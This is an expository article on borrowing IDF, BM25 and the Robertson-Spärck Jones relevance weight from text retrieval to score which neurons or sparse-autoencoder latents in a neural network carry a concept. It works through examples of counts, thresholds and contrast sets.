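# Using IDF and BM25 theory to find the parts of a neural network that carry a concept

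## What is borrowed from search engines, and what it is meant to show

Inverse document frequency (IDF) and BM25 are formulas that search systems use to rank text documents. IDF gives more weight to words that appear in fewer documents, and BM25 also accounts for how often a word occurs in each document. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, some researchers now use scores of the same form to find the parts of a network that respond to one concept and to little else.

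Which neurons in a language model carry the concept "chemistry"? Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024) studied nearly this question in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*. They used Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, which has 352,256 neurons (32 layers of 11,008). They gave it high-school exam questions in chemistry and five other subjects, and scored each neuron by multiplying two factors. One factor estimated how much the neuron contributed to the right answer. The other, which has the form of IDF, lowered the score of neurons that turned up for many different questions.

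### Neurons, latents and the texts to test them on

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer computes values from the list and adds them to the numbers already there. Part of each layer's computation uses intermediate units called neurons. A neuron's activation is its value at one token of one input, so an input of fifty tokens produces fifty activations per neuron. A neuron fires when its activation exceeds a threshold the researcher has chosen.

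Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated concepts, so finding the ones that carry chemistry takes more than checking each neuron in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron ends up serving many concepts. They call this a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough dimensions for every concept.

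The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its first half turns the activations at a token into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is called a latent. The second half uses the few nonzero entries to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can. In *Latent Terms*, for example, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, of which 16 are active at any one token. Each latent has a direction, a fixed pattern that the second half adds to the rebuilt activations in proportion to how active the latent is. Researchers hope that each latent will respond to one concept. Latents come closer to this than neurons do, although the SAE is trained only to rebuild activations accurately from a few active latents, without any concept labels.

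Neurons and latents are both components, meaning units of a network that a researcher can score and can also change.

Scoring components for chemistry requires two sets of texts. Texts in the concept set contain the concept, while those in the contrast set do not and serve as background. Sorting texts takes judgement, because whether a concept is present often depends on context. Barez and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a lender. A film review that praises the chemistry between the two leads belongs in the contrast set. Without such examples, we couldn't tell whether a component responds to the science or just to the word.

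A specificity score is computed from activations alone and is high when a component responds to the concept and to little else. The score Chen and colleagues used is a hybrid by this definition, because computing its first factor requires more than activations.

### Why rare words count for more

A search engine uses an index that lists, for every term, the documents containing it. *Simple, proven approaches to text retrieval* (Robertson and Spärck Jones, 1994) describes a system that drops words like "of" from the query and reduces the rest to stems, so that "acids" matches "acid". It gives each remaining term a weight, scores each document by adding up the weights of the query terms it contains, and ranks the documents by score. The ranking therefore depends on the weights. If every term counted the same, a document that matches a query on "method" and "result" would rank level with one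 that matches on "titration" and "acid".

Karen Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, came to this problem while automatically building classes of related terms, so that a query could match documents on substitutes for its own words. She recalled in *IDF term weighting and IR research lessons* (2004) that the classes did not improve retrieval as predicted, because terms that occurred in many documents dominated them. Giving these terms more chances to match pulled in irrelevant documents faster than relevant ones.

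Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, tried removing the most common terms from three test collections and found that this did more harm than keeping them, because people also use common terms in their requests. In one collection of 200 documents, the stem "flow-" occurred in 144 documents and in 12 of the 42 requests. Without the most frequent terms, the highest share of relevant documents that a search could reach fell by at least 30 per cent, and in one collection it fell from 75 per cent to 25.

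So she kept every term and gave the rare ones more weight. Her colleague Roger Needham supplied a formula in which a term loses roughly one point of weight each time the number of documents containing it doubles. In the collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 of them has a weight of 2, and a term found in three has a weight of 7. A document that matches a request on two terms, one found in 15 documents and the other in 43, scores 5 + 3 = 8. A document that matches on terms found in three and seven documents scores 7 + 6 = 13. Counting matching terms without weights would have given both documents the same score. The weights improved retrieval on all three collections. Modern IDF is a smooth version of this formula, the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those that contain the term.

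The reasoning behind the formula is more relevant to neural networks than the arithmetic is. Indexers had judged a term's specificity by its meaning, so "tea" was more specific than "beverage". Spärck Jones proposed to treat specificity as "a statistical rather than semantic property of index terms". If most documents in a collection contain a term, it is no better than a vague one at distinguishing them, however precise its meaning. Specificity in this sense depends on the collection as well as the term. A component's score will likewise depend on the contrast set, and can change when that set changes even if the network does not.

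IDF depends only on whether a term occurs in a document. BM25, which came out of experiments in the 1990s, multiplies a weight like IDF by a factor that grows with the number of occurrences. Each further occurrence adds less than the one before, and the factor stays below a fixed limit. The same count also gives a smaller factor in a longer document, because longer documents tend to repeat words. A term that occurs once in a document of average length gets its IDF weight.

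IDF had no theory behind it in 1972. Robertson's *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* calls the original measure a heuristic and argues that a proper justification came later. In 1976 he and Spärck Jones published a model that ranks documents by their probability of being relevant. It gives each term a weight, now called the Robertson-Spärck Jones (RSJ) weight, that compares how often the term occurs in relevant and in non-relevant documents. According to Robertson's web page *Inverse Document Frequency* (2005), others showed in 1979 that IDF approximates this weight when nobody knows which documents are relevant. The argument for BM25 adds a hidden property called eliteness, which is whether a document is really about what the term stands for.

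### Putting components in the place of words

The translation from search to networks is short.

| In a search engine | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| a term | a component |
| a document | an input |
| the term occurs in the document | the component fires on the input |
| how often the term occurs | how strongly the component fires |
| the document is relevant | the concept is present in the input |
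| relevant and non-relevant documents | concept set and contrast set |

Clavié and colleagues did part of this literally, using the latents of an SAE as the vocabulary of a search engine. They ran BM25 over the latents and got a working document search. BM25 needs sparse features whose frequencies, magnitudes and lengths mean something, but as they point out, those features don't have to be words.

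Search engines use IDF and BM25 to rank documents, whereas someone looking for chemistry components already has labeled inputs and needs to rank the components. Search has a less well-known counterpart to this. When a user marks a few results as relevant, the system can rank the terms in those documents and add the best ten or twenty to the query. Robertson warns that the best weight for scoring documents is the wrong one for choosing which terms to add, so Robertson and Spärck Jones multiply the relevance weight by the number of relevant documents that contain the term. Otherwise, a term that occurs in a single relevant document and nowhere else can have a high weight and be nearly useless, as can a latent that has fired only once, on a chemistry text.

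A search engine usually has to estimate which documents are relevant. The reversal makes this easier, because an interpretability researcher has already sorted the inputs and can count how many of the relevant ones a latent fires on. But IDF alone doesn't measure whether a latent has anything to do with chemistry. In search, the user supplies the topic by typing the word, whereas nobody types the name of a latent. A latent that fires on three inputs in a thousand gets the same IDF whether those inputs are about titration or medieval tax law. The RSJ weight uses the concept set to tie the score to the concept, and the score of Chen and colleagues uses the estimated contribution to the answer.

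### Four claims in one phrase

A deeper difference between a word and a component is in what they do. A chemistry paper is still a chemistry paper without the word "titration", because the word is only a sign of the topic, but later layers of a network compute with a component's activation. People who say that a component "carries" chemistry usually mean more than that it fires on chemistry texts. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. They reasonably say that this neuron corresponds to the concept of blue, but the example combines several findings, and a real component may show only some of them.

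The weakest claim is that the component detects the concept, meaning that its firing is evidence that the concept is in the input. Suppose a component fires on 90 per cent of chemistry texts and on 30 per cent of all others. Its firing triples the odds that the text is about chemistry. But if only one text in a hundred is about chemistry, roughly 97 of every 100 firings are on other texts. Counting firings on each kind of text is enough to establish detection. The stronger claims need other methods. Probing tests whether the concept can be read from the component. Attribution predicts whether the component affects the output, while ablation measures that effect and can also show whether it is specific to the concept.

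Probing means training a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to tell the concept set from the contrast set by activations alone. If the classifier also does well on inputs it was not trained on, the concept can be read from those activations. Probing differs from detection partly because a probe can combine thousands of components that are each nearly useless alone, and partly because it can use a component's inactivity as evidence. For example, a component that stops firing whenever chemistry comes up is useful to a probe, even though its firing is evidence against chemistry. A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control run with random labels.

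A component affects chemistry if changing it changes what the model outputs about chemistry. Attribution estimates this effect from the gradient, the rate at which a chosen output changes for a small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by an intended change in the activations predicts that change's effect on the output without making the change.

Ablation sets a component's activation to zero, or to an average value, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. Steering adds to the activation, or adds a multiple of a latent's direction. Either can show that an effect is real. If the experimenter also records outputs unrelated to chemistry, either can show whether the effect is specific, meaning that those outputs stay the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures specificity by dividing the effect on the target by the effect on everything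 else, so a ratio near 1 means general damage. Chen and colleagues use a similar ratio, between questions related to the neurons and questions from unrelated fields.

Some of the neurons that scored well in the search represented the option letters of the multiple-choice format, or words like "and". Many tasks depend on such components, whatever they fire on, so ablating one might well spoil the geography answers along with the chemistry answers. A high specificity score therefore doesn't show that changing a component will have a specific effect on the output, because the score only describes what the component fires on.

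Experiments have found cases where these distinctions matter. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates latents that capture patterns in the input from latents that influence the model's output, and shows a latent that captures an input pattern well but influences the output poorly. In models that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds both information that a probe can decode but the model no longer uses, and activations that affect the answer although a probe can decode little from them.

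Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why no amount of observation can show that activations cause a behaviour. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be read from that layer. But something else encoded in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations would not affect whether the model refuses. An intervention can rule this out for the prompts tested, but it does not show that refusal comes about only at that layer. In practice researchers often skip this step. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional."

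The RSJ weight and BM25 are based on a theory of the probability that a document is relevant, given the terms it contains. The same theory also provided a justification for IDF after IDF had been proposed. Which of the four claims does the theory support when network components take the place of terms?

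## Building the table of counts

The theory behind the RSJ weight and BM25 starts from counts of documents. Applying it to a component of a network takes only four counts: the total number of inputs, how many contain the concept, how many the component fires on, and how many of those contain the concept. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts, of which 200 are about chemistry. Component A fires on 160 of the chemistry texts and 40 of the others.

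| | Chemistry | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| A does not fire | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

IDF and the RSJ weight use only the counts in this table. A network produces a number for every component at every token, so the researcher has to decide how to turn those numbers into counts. Different decisions can give the same component very different counts.

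### Neurons or latents

A good reason to count neurons is that they are part of the model itself. An SAE rebuilds the model's activations imperfectly, and whatever it fails to rebuild is missing from the latents' counts. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) gives a sense of this loss for a model that represents each document as a single vector. When a search used vectors rebuilt from 32 active latents, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.721 to 0.573 on one test collection.

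Latents are much easier to count because so few are active at any one token. Clavié and colleagues found that the frequencies of their latents roughly follow the same pattern as word frequencies, where the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one.

IDF seems to help much more with latents than with raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests search for the same mathematical statement across two proof languages. They turned each statement into a list of latents, multiplied each latent by its IDF, and ranked the candidates by similarity. The score is 1 when the right statement comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on, averaged over all statements. On the hardest pair of languages, latents scored 0.661 with IDF and 0.095 without it. The model's raw activations scored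 0.251 with a version of IDF and 0.210 without it. An equally sparse set of random directions scored 0.146 with IDF, so sparsity alone does not explain the gain. The raw activations were the numbers that pass from layer to layer, so the experiment doesn't show how well IDF works on neurons.

### From tokens to texts

If each text has 200 tokens, counting by token gives two million observations, but most of them have a misleading label, because every "the" in a chemistry text counts as chemistry. A latent that fires only on the names of acids might fire on four tokens of every chemistry text, and in a count by token it would appear to miss 98 per cent of the concept. Tokens from one text also resemble each other, so two million tokens are much weaker evidence than two million separate texts.

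Counting by token makes sense when the label belongs to the token, for instance when someone has marked every name of an acid. Yang and colleagues use a similar method, in which the model reads each term in its context but they keep only the activations at the term's own tokens. Counting by sentence is a compromise between counting by token and counting by text. The concept fills more of a sentence than of a text, but someone has to label each sentence, and a sentence like "It then turned pink" is about chemistry only because of the sentence before it.

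If the question is whether a text is about chemistry, it is natural to count texts. The researcher then has to pool the activations, reducing a component's 200 values to one. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses latents to choose training examples, gives this as a reason for taking the last token and reports a small advantage over the mean. The mean dilutes a component that fires on only a few tokens. The maximum preserves such a component, but a single outlier can decide the result.

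The best rule appears to depend on the purpose. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the maximum was better than the mean at detecting false statements by language models in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the maximum worse than the last token in every case, but the directions it scored had been fitted at the last token, so they may not suit other positions. Some rules are more selective, such as one in *PoolBench* (2026) that averages over only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

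In a table of firings, taking the maximum over tokens means that a component fires on a text if it fires on at least one token. The count therefore depends on the length of the text. A component that fires on a random 1 per cent of tokens will fire on about 39 per cent of texts with 50 tokens and 87 per cent of texts with 200. If the chemistry texts are longer than the rest, such a component will seem to detect chemistry.

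Length may have caused a similar problem in a study of real neurons. Gao (2024), in *neuro2voc*, used recordings of 75 neurons in a zebra finch to identify which of seven syllables it was singing. One method used TF-IDF, which multiplies a term's frequency in a document by the term's IDF. Each neuron was treated as a term and each sung syllable as a document. One type of classifier got 80.0 per cent right with TF-IDF, 77.3 per cent with average firing rates and 91.5 per cent with raw counts of firings. Gao warns against trusting the raw-count figure, because longer syllables contain more firings and the classifier may have learned their length.

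With latents, the order of encoding and averaging also matters. Yang and colleagues encode each token with the SAE before averaging, because averaging the model's activations first lost latents that fire on only part of a term. Clavié and colleagues also encode first, but then sum each latent's activations over the text. In their search engine, summing worked slightly better than taking the maximum, probably because a sum preserves evidence from repeated weak firings.

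### Rare among texts or rare among concepts

For IDF, a "document" can be one text or all the texts on a concept, and the two choices can give completely different results. Suppose the 10,000 texts fall into 50 concepts of 200 texts each. One component fires on a single text from every concept, while another fires on all the chemistry texts and nothing else. With natural logarithms, their IDFs are:

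| Component fires on | IDF over texts | IDF over concepts |
|---|---|---|
| one text from every concept | log(10,000/50) = 5.3 | log(50/50) = 0 |
| all 200 chemistry texts | log(10,000/200) = 3.9 | log(50/1) = 3.9 |

IDF over texts helps describe a text. In one example from *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, a passage on the cost of living in the 1960s most strongly activated a latent for definitions, but after IDF weighting, a latent for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 ranked first. IDF over concepts is better suited to finding components specific to one concept, but it requires labels for many concepts, and the result depends on how finely the list divides them. It also requires a rule for when a component "occurs in" a concept. If one firing is enough, a component that fires on a random 1 per cent of texts will occur in about 87 per cent of the concepts.

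In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) used whole concepts as documents, and also tried the reverse. They worked with film recommenders that compress a user's favourite films into a short list of numbers, then expand it into a score for every film. They inserted an SAE in the middle, with 8,192 latents, 16 of them active at a time. Neither network was trained on descriptions of the films, and the labels came afterwards from tags that users had given to films, such as "love story" or "david lynch".

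To connect tags with latents, they ran each film through the encoder alone, as if a user had liked nothing else. They multiplied the resulting activations by how often users had given the film each tag, and added up the products over all films. This gave a table of tags against latents, from which they computed TF-IDF in two orientations:

- **Latents as terms, tags as documents.** A latent loses weight if it is active for many tags. For each tag, Spišák and colleagues call the latent with the highest score the most representative.
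- **Tags as terms, latents as documents.** A tag loses weight if many latents are active for it. Here they call the latent with the highest score for a tag the most unique.

In the second orientation, a tag's IDF is the same for every latent, so it does not affect which latent ranks highest for that tag. The ranking depends entirely on the frequency factor, presumably the tag's share of the latent's total activity. IDF helps to choose a latent for a given tag only in the first orientation.

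Many of the matches made sense. One latent was the most unique for "superhero", "super-hero" and "comic book", and another for "hannibal lecter", "fbi" and three actors from the Hannibal Lecter films. A third was the most unique for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi". Counts cannot separate concepts that occur in the same inputs, and Spišák and colleagues suspect that this third match is largely due to the first *Star Wars* film, the most frequently tagged film in the data, which has all three tags.

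They then steered the recommendations by mixing a user's latents with extra activity in the chosen latent. For a user who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, boosting the "love story" latent brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*. In a larger test, they steered each user towards the tag that stood out most in films they had held back from that user's history. With ELSA, a linear recommender, mild steering worked for both choices of latent. The representative latents worked better because the unique ones could boost only a fraction of the films with the tag. With MultVAE, a recommender based on probability distributions, the representative latents failed completely because many tags shared the same latent. The unique latents worked somewhat better, but less well than steering in ELSA.

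This is surprising because the latents in MultVAE had looked more selective. Compared with the average tag, individual tags concentrated their activity on fewer latents in MultVAE than in ELSA, and individual latents responded to fewer tags. So activation statistics that looked good did not guarantee good steering. However, the comparison is confounded because the SAE also reconstructed MultVAE's activations less accurately.

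### What counts as firing

Neurons in older networks often used ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Their activations were either positive or zero, so zero was an obvious threshold. Llama-2-7B, the model in Chen and colleagues' chemistry experiment, instead uses a gated function called SwiGLU. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains, each neuron computes a gate value and a linear value from its input, and its activation is Swish(gate) × linear. Swish(x) is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x when x is large and slightly negative when x is a little below zero.

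| Gate value | Linear value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |

With a threshold at zero, the neuron fires in the first and third rows. The second row counts as not firing, although its activation is as strong as in the first. The threshold tests whether the two values have the same sign. If each value were positive half the time, independently of the other, the neuron would fire on half of all tokens.

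The sign of the activation is also arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both a neuron's linear input weights and its output weights leaves its effect on the network unchanged. But this change also reverses the sign of every activation, so a threshold at zero would then count the neuron as firing on exactly the tokens where it didn't fire before.

Negative gate values also affect the model's performance. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set them to zero in about 1 per cent of the neurons in each layer of three gated models, choosing the neurons whose gate values were distributed least like a bell curve. The models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They had to do the same to a fifth to a half of the neurons, chosen from those with the most bell-shaped distributions,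 to harm the prediction of ordinary text equally, and this left grammar largely intact.

The usual alternative to a threshold of zero is a percentile. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried one method with a threshold of zero and another with the 90th percentile, and the two selected largely different neurons. The methods also scored the firings differently, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference in selected neurons.

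If the threshold for each neuron is the 90th percentile of its own values over all 10,000 texts, every neuron fires on 1,000 texts and has the same IDF. The RSJ weight remains usable because neurons can still differ in how many of their 1,000 texts are about chemistry. A researcher can keep the information in the sign by counting strong positive and strong negative activations as two separate components.

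For latents, zero is a sensible threshold because the SAE sets most of them to zero. The SAEs that Yang and colleagues used learn a threshold for each latent. Clavié and colleagues keep only the 16 strongest latents at each token, so a latent whose concept is present can be dropped because others are stronger.

### The contrast set and five components

The contrast set determines what counts as rare. When Yang and colleagues computed IDF from general text instead of the statements they were matching, the score on the hardest pair fell from 0.661 to 0.190. When they used 3,000 other theorems in the target language, it was 0.588. The IDF from general text did not reflect which latents were common in these proof languages. Similarly, if the chemistry texts are exam questions and the contrast set is news, components that respond to exam questions will look specific to chemistry. Adding physics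 and biology exam questions to the contrast set would help identify these components. Texts on unrelated subjects are also needed to identify components that respond to both chemistry and something quite different.

The contrast set also has to be large. Component A fires on 40 of the 9,800 other texts. In a random sample of 200 of them, it would fire on fewer than one on average, so it could easily appear to fire only on texts about the concept.

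Four more components will serve as comparisons for A. The texts are the same, and 500 of the 9,800 others are about tennis.

| Component | Fires on chemistry texts (of 200) | Fires on other texts (of 9,800) | All firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| B | 190 | 1,900 | 2,090 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 180 | 450, all about tennis | 630 |

B fires on more of the chemistry texts than A does, but ten out of eleven of its firings are on other texts. All three of C's firings are on chemistry texts, but three is a small sample, and C misses 197 chemistry texts. D fires as rarely as C and is unrelated to chemistry. E is polysemantic and fires on 90 per cent of both the chemistry texts and the tennis texts. Its two-by-two table shows only that it fires on 4.6 per cent of the contrast set, and if the contrast set had no tennis texts, the table would show no wrong firings.

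## Weighing whether a component fires: the relevance weight and IDF

To rank the five components, a researcher needs one number for each. In *Relevance weighting of search terms* (1976), Robertson and Spärck Jones derived such a number, the RSJ weight, from a general theory of how to rank documents. The derivation makes several assumptions, some of which suit components better than words.

### From ranking texts to weighing a component

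The theory starts from the probability ranking principle, which holds that a search system does best if it ranks documents by their probability of being relevant, calculated from whatever evidence it has. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, also assume that a document is either relevant or not, and that its relevance doesn't depend on other documents. They admit that both assumptions are arguable in search. For example, a second article with the same facts may be useless to someone who has just read the first. Concept labels fit the assumptions better, since a text about titration is about chemistry whatever else is in the collection. Borderline texts, such as a recipe that explains baking soda, are still hard to label yes or no.

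In the network version, the system ranks texts by the probability that they are about chemistry, and its evidence is which components fire. Ranking by odds gives the same order as ranking by probability and makes the arithmetic simpler. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | chemistry) / P(evidence | other)

In the example, 200 texts are about chemistry and 9,800 are not, so the odds that a text is about chemistry are 1:49 before any evidence. A fires 196 times as often on chemistry texts (80 per cent) as on the others (0.41 per cent), so its firing multiplies the odds by 196, to 4:1. This matches the table of counts, where A fires on 160 chemistry texts and 40 others.

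The prior odds that a text is about the concept are the same for every text, so they don't affect the ranking and the theory drops them. The weight therefore doesn't give the share of a component's firings that are on the concept, because that share also depends on how common the concept is. Robertson and Zaragoza warn that converting the scores back into probabilities is hard because it requires quantities that the theory dropped.

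Suppose that A and B both fire on a text. B fires on 95 per cent of chemistry texts and 19.4 per cent of the others, a ratio of 4.9. Under the theory, we multiply the two ratios, so the odds become 19.6 to 1. This is correct only if A and B fire independently of each other within the chemistry texts and also within the other texts.

Independence within each set is a weaker assumption than independence over the whole collection. Two components that both respond to chemistry will often fire together because chemistry texts set off both. If A and B are independent within each set, they should fire together on about 160 of the 10,000 texts, compared with 42 if they were independent overall. Robertson and Zaragoza also cite William Cooper's result that an even weaker assumption is enough: any association between the terms must be equally strong in the relevant and the non-relevant documents. Even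 this assumption can fail for components that respond to the same words, which causes errors when researchers combine many of them in a probe. But the assumption matters only for combining components. The ratio of 196 for A alone follows from Bayes' rule and the counts, whatever the other components do.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Let p be the share of chemistry texts on which a component fires and q the share of other texts. The component adds log(p/q) to a text's score if it fires, and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't.

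A search engine would have to add the second number for every query term that a document lacks, which is slow. So the theory subtracts that number from the term's contribution in both cases. Every document's score shifts by the same amount, the order stays as it was, and absent terms now contribute zero. A term that is present contributes

RSJ weight = log(p/q) − log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = log( p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) )

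The relevance weight is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the odds that the component fires on a chemistry text divided by the odds that it fires on another text. A weight of zero means the component fires equally often on both kinds of text, and a negative weight means it fires less often on chemistry.

Search engines compute the relevance weight only for terms in the query and give every other term a weight of zero. Robertson and Zaragoza defend this as the neutral assumption when nothing connects a term with the query. A researcher with labelled texts doesn't need this assumption and can compute a weight for every component in the network.

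### Estimating the weight from counts

Suppose that R of N texts are about chemistry, and that the component fires on n texts, r of which are about chemistry. The obvious estimates are p = r/R and q = (n − r)/(N − R). These estimates fail for C and D. C never fires outside chemistry, so its q is zero and its weight is infinite. D never fires on chemistry, so its p is zero and its weight is minus infinity.

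Robertson and Spärck Jones avoid this by adding 0.5 to each of the four cells of the table:

RSJ weight = log( (r + 0.5)(N − R − n + r + 0.5) / ((n − r + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5)) )

The correction has the same effect as adding one text to each set, on which the component half fired. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois (2022) justify it by Bayesian estimation. For A, the corrected weight is log(160.5 × 9,760.5 / (40.5 × 40.5)) = 6.86, compared with 6.88 without the correction.

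The next table gives the weight of each of the five components, along with the formula's two terms, log(p/q) for firing and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) for not firing. The weight is the first term minus the second, apart from rounding. All values use natural logarithms and the corrected counts.

| Component | If it fires | If it does not fire | RSJ weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.26 | −1.60 | 6.86 |
| B | 1.59 | −2.74 | 4.32 |
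| C | 5.83 | −0.02 | 5.85 |
| D | 1.94 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| E | 2.97 | −2.24 | 5.21 |

A ranks first, as it should. B's weight is also fairly high, but most of it comes from how rarely B misses a chemistry text. The odds of chemistry rise less than fivefold when B fires, but fall by a factor of about 15 when it doesn't. If detection means that a component's firing is evidence for the concept, the first column measures detection more directly than the RSJ weight does.

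C ranks second based on three firings, and its weight depends largely on the correction. Adding 0.1 to each cell instead of 0.5 would raise C's weight to 7.34, ahead of A, while adding 1 would lower it to 5.29. A's weight would stay between 6.84 and 6.88. The usual standard error of a log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. With the corrected counts, it is 0.24 for A and 1.5 for C, so the data barely constrain C's weight.

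D's weight is positive even though D never fires on a chemistry text, because the added half-firing is a larger share of the 200 chemistry texts than D's three real firings are of the 9,800 others. At these set sizes, a component that never fires on chemistry gets a positive weight if it fires on fewer than 24 of the other texts. A latent that never fires at all gets 3.89, twice D's weight. This rarely affects search engines, because a word that occurs in no document is not in the index, but anyone who computes the weight for every latent in an SAE should first remove the latents with very few firings. Making the two sets equal in size also removes the bias, but it means discarding most of the contrast texts.

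E shows how much the weight depends on the contrast set. If the researcher had left out the tennis texts, E's weight would be 12.0 instead of 5.21, far above A's, even though the counts and arithmetic would be correct.

Labelling errors also affect the weight. In search, a user usually marks only a few relevant documents, and the standard approach is to treat all the rest as non-relevant. Robertson and Zaragoza report that this works better than using only the documents a user has judged, because the few the user rejected are not typical of the collection. Some of the rest are relevant, which introduces a small bias. The bias can be larger for a researcher who has marked some chemistry texts and uses everything else as the contrast set. Suppose the researcher has found only 50 of the 200 chemistry texts, and A and E fire on the same shares of these as before. The 150 missed texts now count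 as wrong inputs. A's weight falls from 6.86 to 5.46, but E's falls only from 5.21 to 4.89, because E already had many wrong firings. Unlabelled chemistry texts in the contrast set therefore lower the weight most for the components that are most specific to chemistry.

### Where IDF comes from when nobody has labelled anything

A search engine normally has no relevance judgements when a user submits a query, so it has n and N for each term, but not r or R. Calculating a weight then requires an assumption about the relevant documents.

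W. Bruce Croft and David Harper made two assumptions in 1979. Since nearly all documents in a collection are irrelevant to any given query, q is close to n/N, the share of all documents that contain the term. They also assumed that p is the same for every query term. Calling this constant p₀ turns the RSJ weight into

log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + log((N − n)/n)

If p₀ is 0.5, the first part is zero. Robertson points out that setting R and r to zero in the corrected RSJ formula has the same effect. The remaining part is almost IDF, because N − n is close to N for any rare term.

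The two differ for common terms. If a term occurs in more than half of the documents, N − n is smaller than n and the weight becomes negative, so a document's score drops when it contains a word the user searched for. Few query terms are that common, but neurons often fire on more than half of the texts, especially when a researcher sets the threshold at zero and counts a text if any token exceeds it. A neuron that fires on 190 of the chemistry texts and 5,810 of the others has a weight of −0.41 under this formula but an RSJ weight of 2.52.

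Robertson and Walker (1997), in *On Relevance Weights with Little Relevance Information*, traced the negative weights to treating p as constant, since a term that occurs in most documents will presumably occur in most relevant documents too. They let p rise from p₀ towards 1 as the term becomes more common, along a curve chosen so that the factor N − n cancels. The weight becomes log(N/n), the usual form of IDF, plus the same constant. The neuron in the example now gets a weight of 0.51.

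Lee (2007), in *IDF Revisited*, found that curve hard to motivate. Robertson and Walker had wanted a straight line but thought it would not lead to a simple formula. Lee showed that it does. A query term should occur more often in relevant documents than in the whole collection, so Lee raises the overall share n/N by adding a constant L to both n and N.

| Derivation | Assumed share of relevant documents with the term | Weight when p₀ = 0.5 or L = N |
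|---|---|---|
| Croft and Harper | p₀, the same for all terms | log((N − n)/n) |
| Robertson and Walker | p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)(N − n)/N) | log(N/n) |
| Lee | (n + L)/(N + L) | log(1 + N/n) |

Lee's assumption is the most plausible one for words. A word that is rare because people prefer a synonym will also be fairly rare in relevant documents, so p should not be constant. Lee also cites measurements by Warren Greiff in which p increased roughly with the logarithm of n, and suggests making L depend on n to match such data.

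None of the three assumptions is plausible for a component picked from a network. A constant p would mean that every component fires on the same share of chemistry texts, but in the example the shares run from 0 to 95 per cent. Robertson and Walker's curve starts at 0.5, which implies that D fires on half of the chemistry texts. Lee's line can fit any one component, but each needs a different L: 39,000 for A, 148,200 for B, 149 for C, −3 for D and 83,700 for E. Making L a function of n doesn't help, because C and D both fire on three texts and would therefore get the same L.

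In Lee's formula, the general weight is log(1 + L/n). If L is zero, the component fires as often on relevant texts as on all texts, and its weight is log(1) = 0 however rare it is. A positive L is reasonable for a word that the user chose, but zero is a better guess for most components, which gives them no weight.

With log(N/n), the IDF is 8.11 for C and D, 3.91 for A, 2.76 for E and 1.57 for B. IDF doesn't use the labels, so A, the best chemistry component, ranks third, behind one with three lucky firings and one with no connection to chemistry. With labels, a researcher can measure p instead of assuming it, which means using the RSJ weight.

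Other derivations of IDF need a comparable assumption about the query. Robertson describes one by Kishore Papineni, which shows that IDF gives the best weights for retrieving a document when the document itself is the query. Robertson notes that this is a simplified relevance model in which exactly one document is relevant and is certain to contain every query term. *Fisher's exact test explains a popular metric in information retrieval* (Sheridan and Onsjö, 2020) reviews a derivation by Thomas Roelleke and Jun Wang in which every query term has probability 1 and every other term has a probability equal to the share of documents that contain it.

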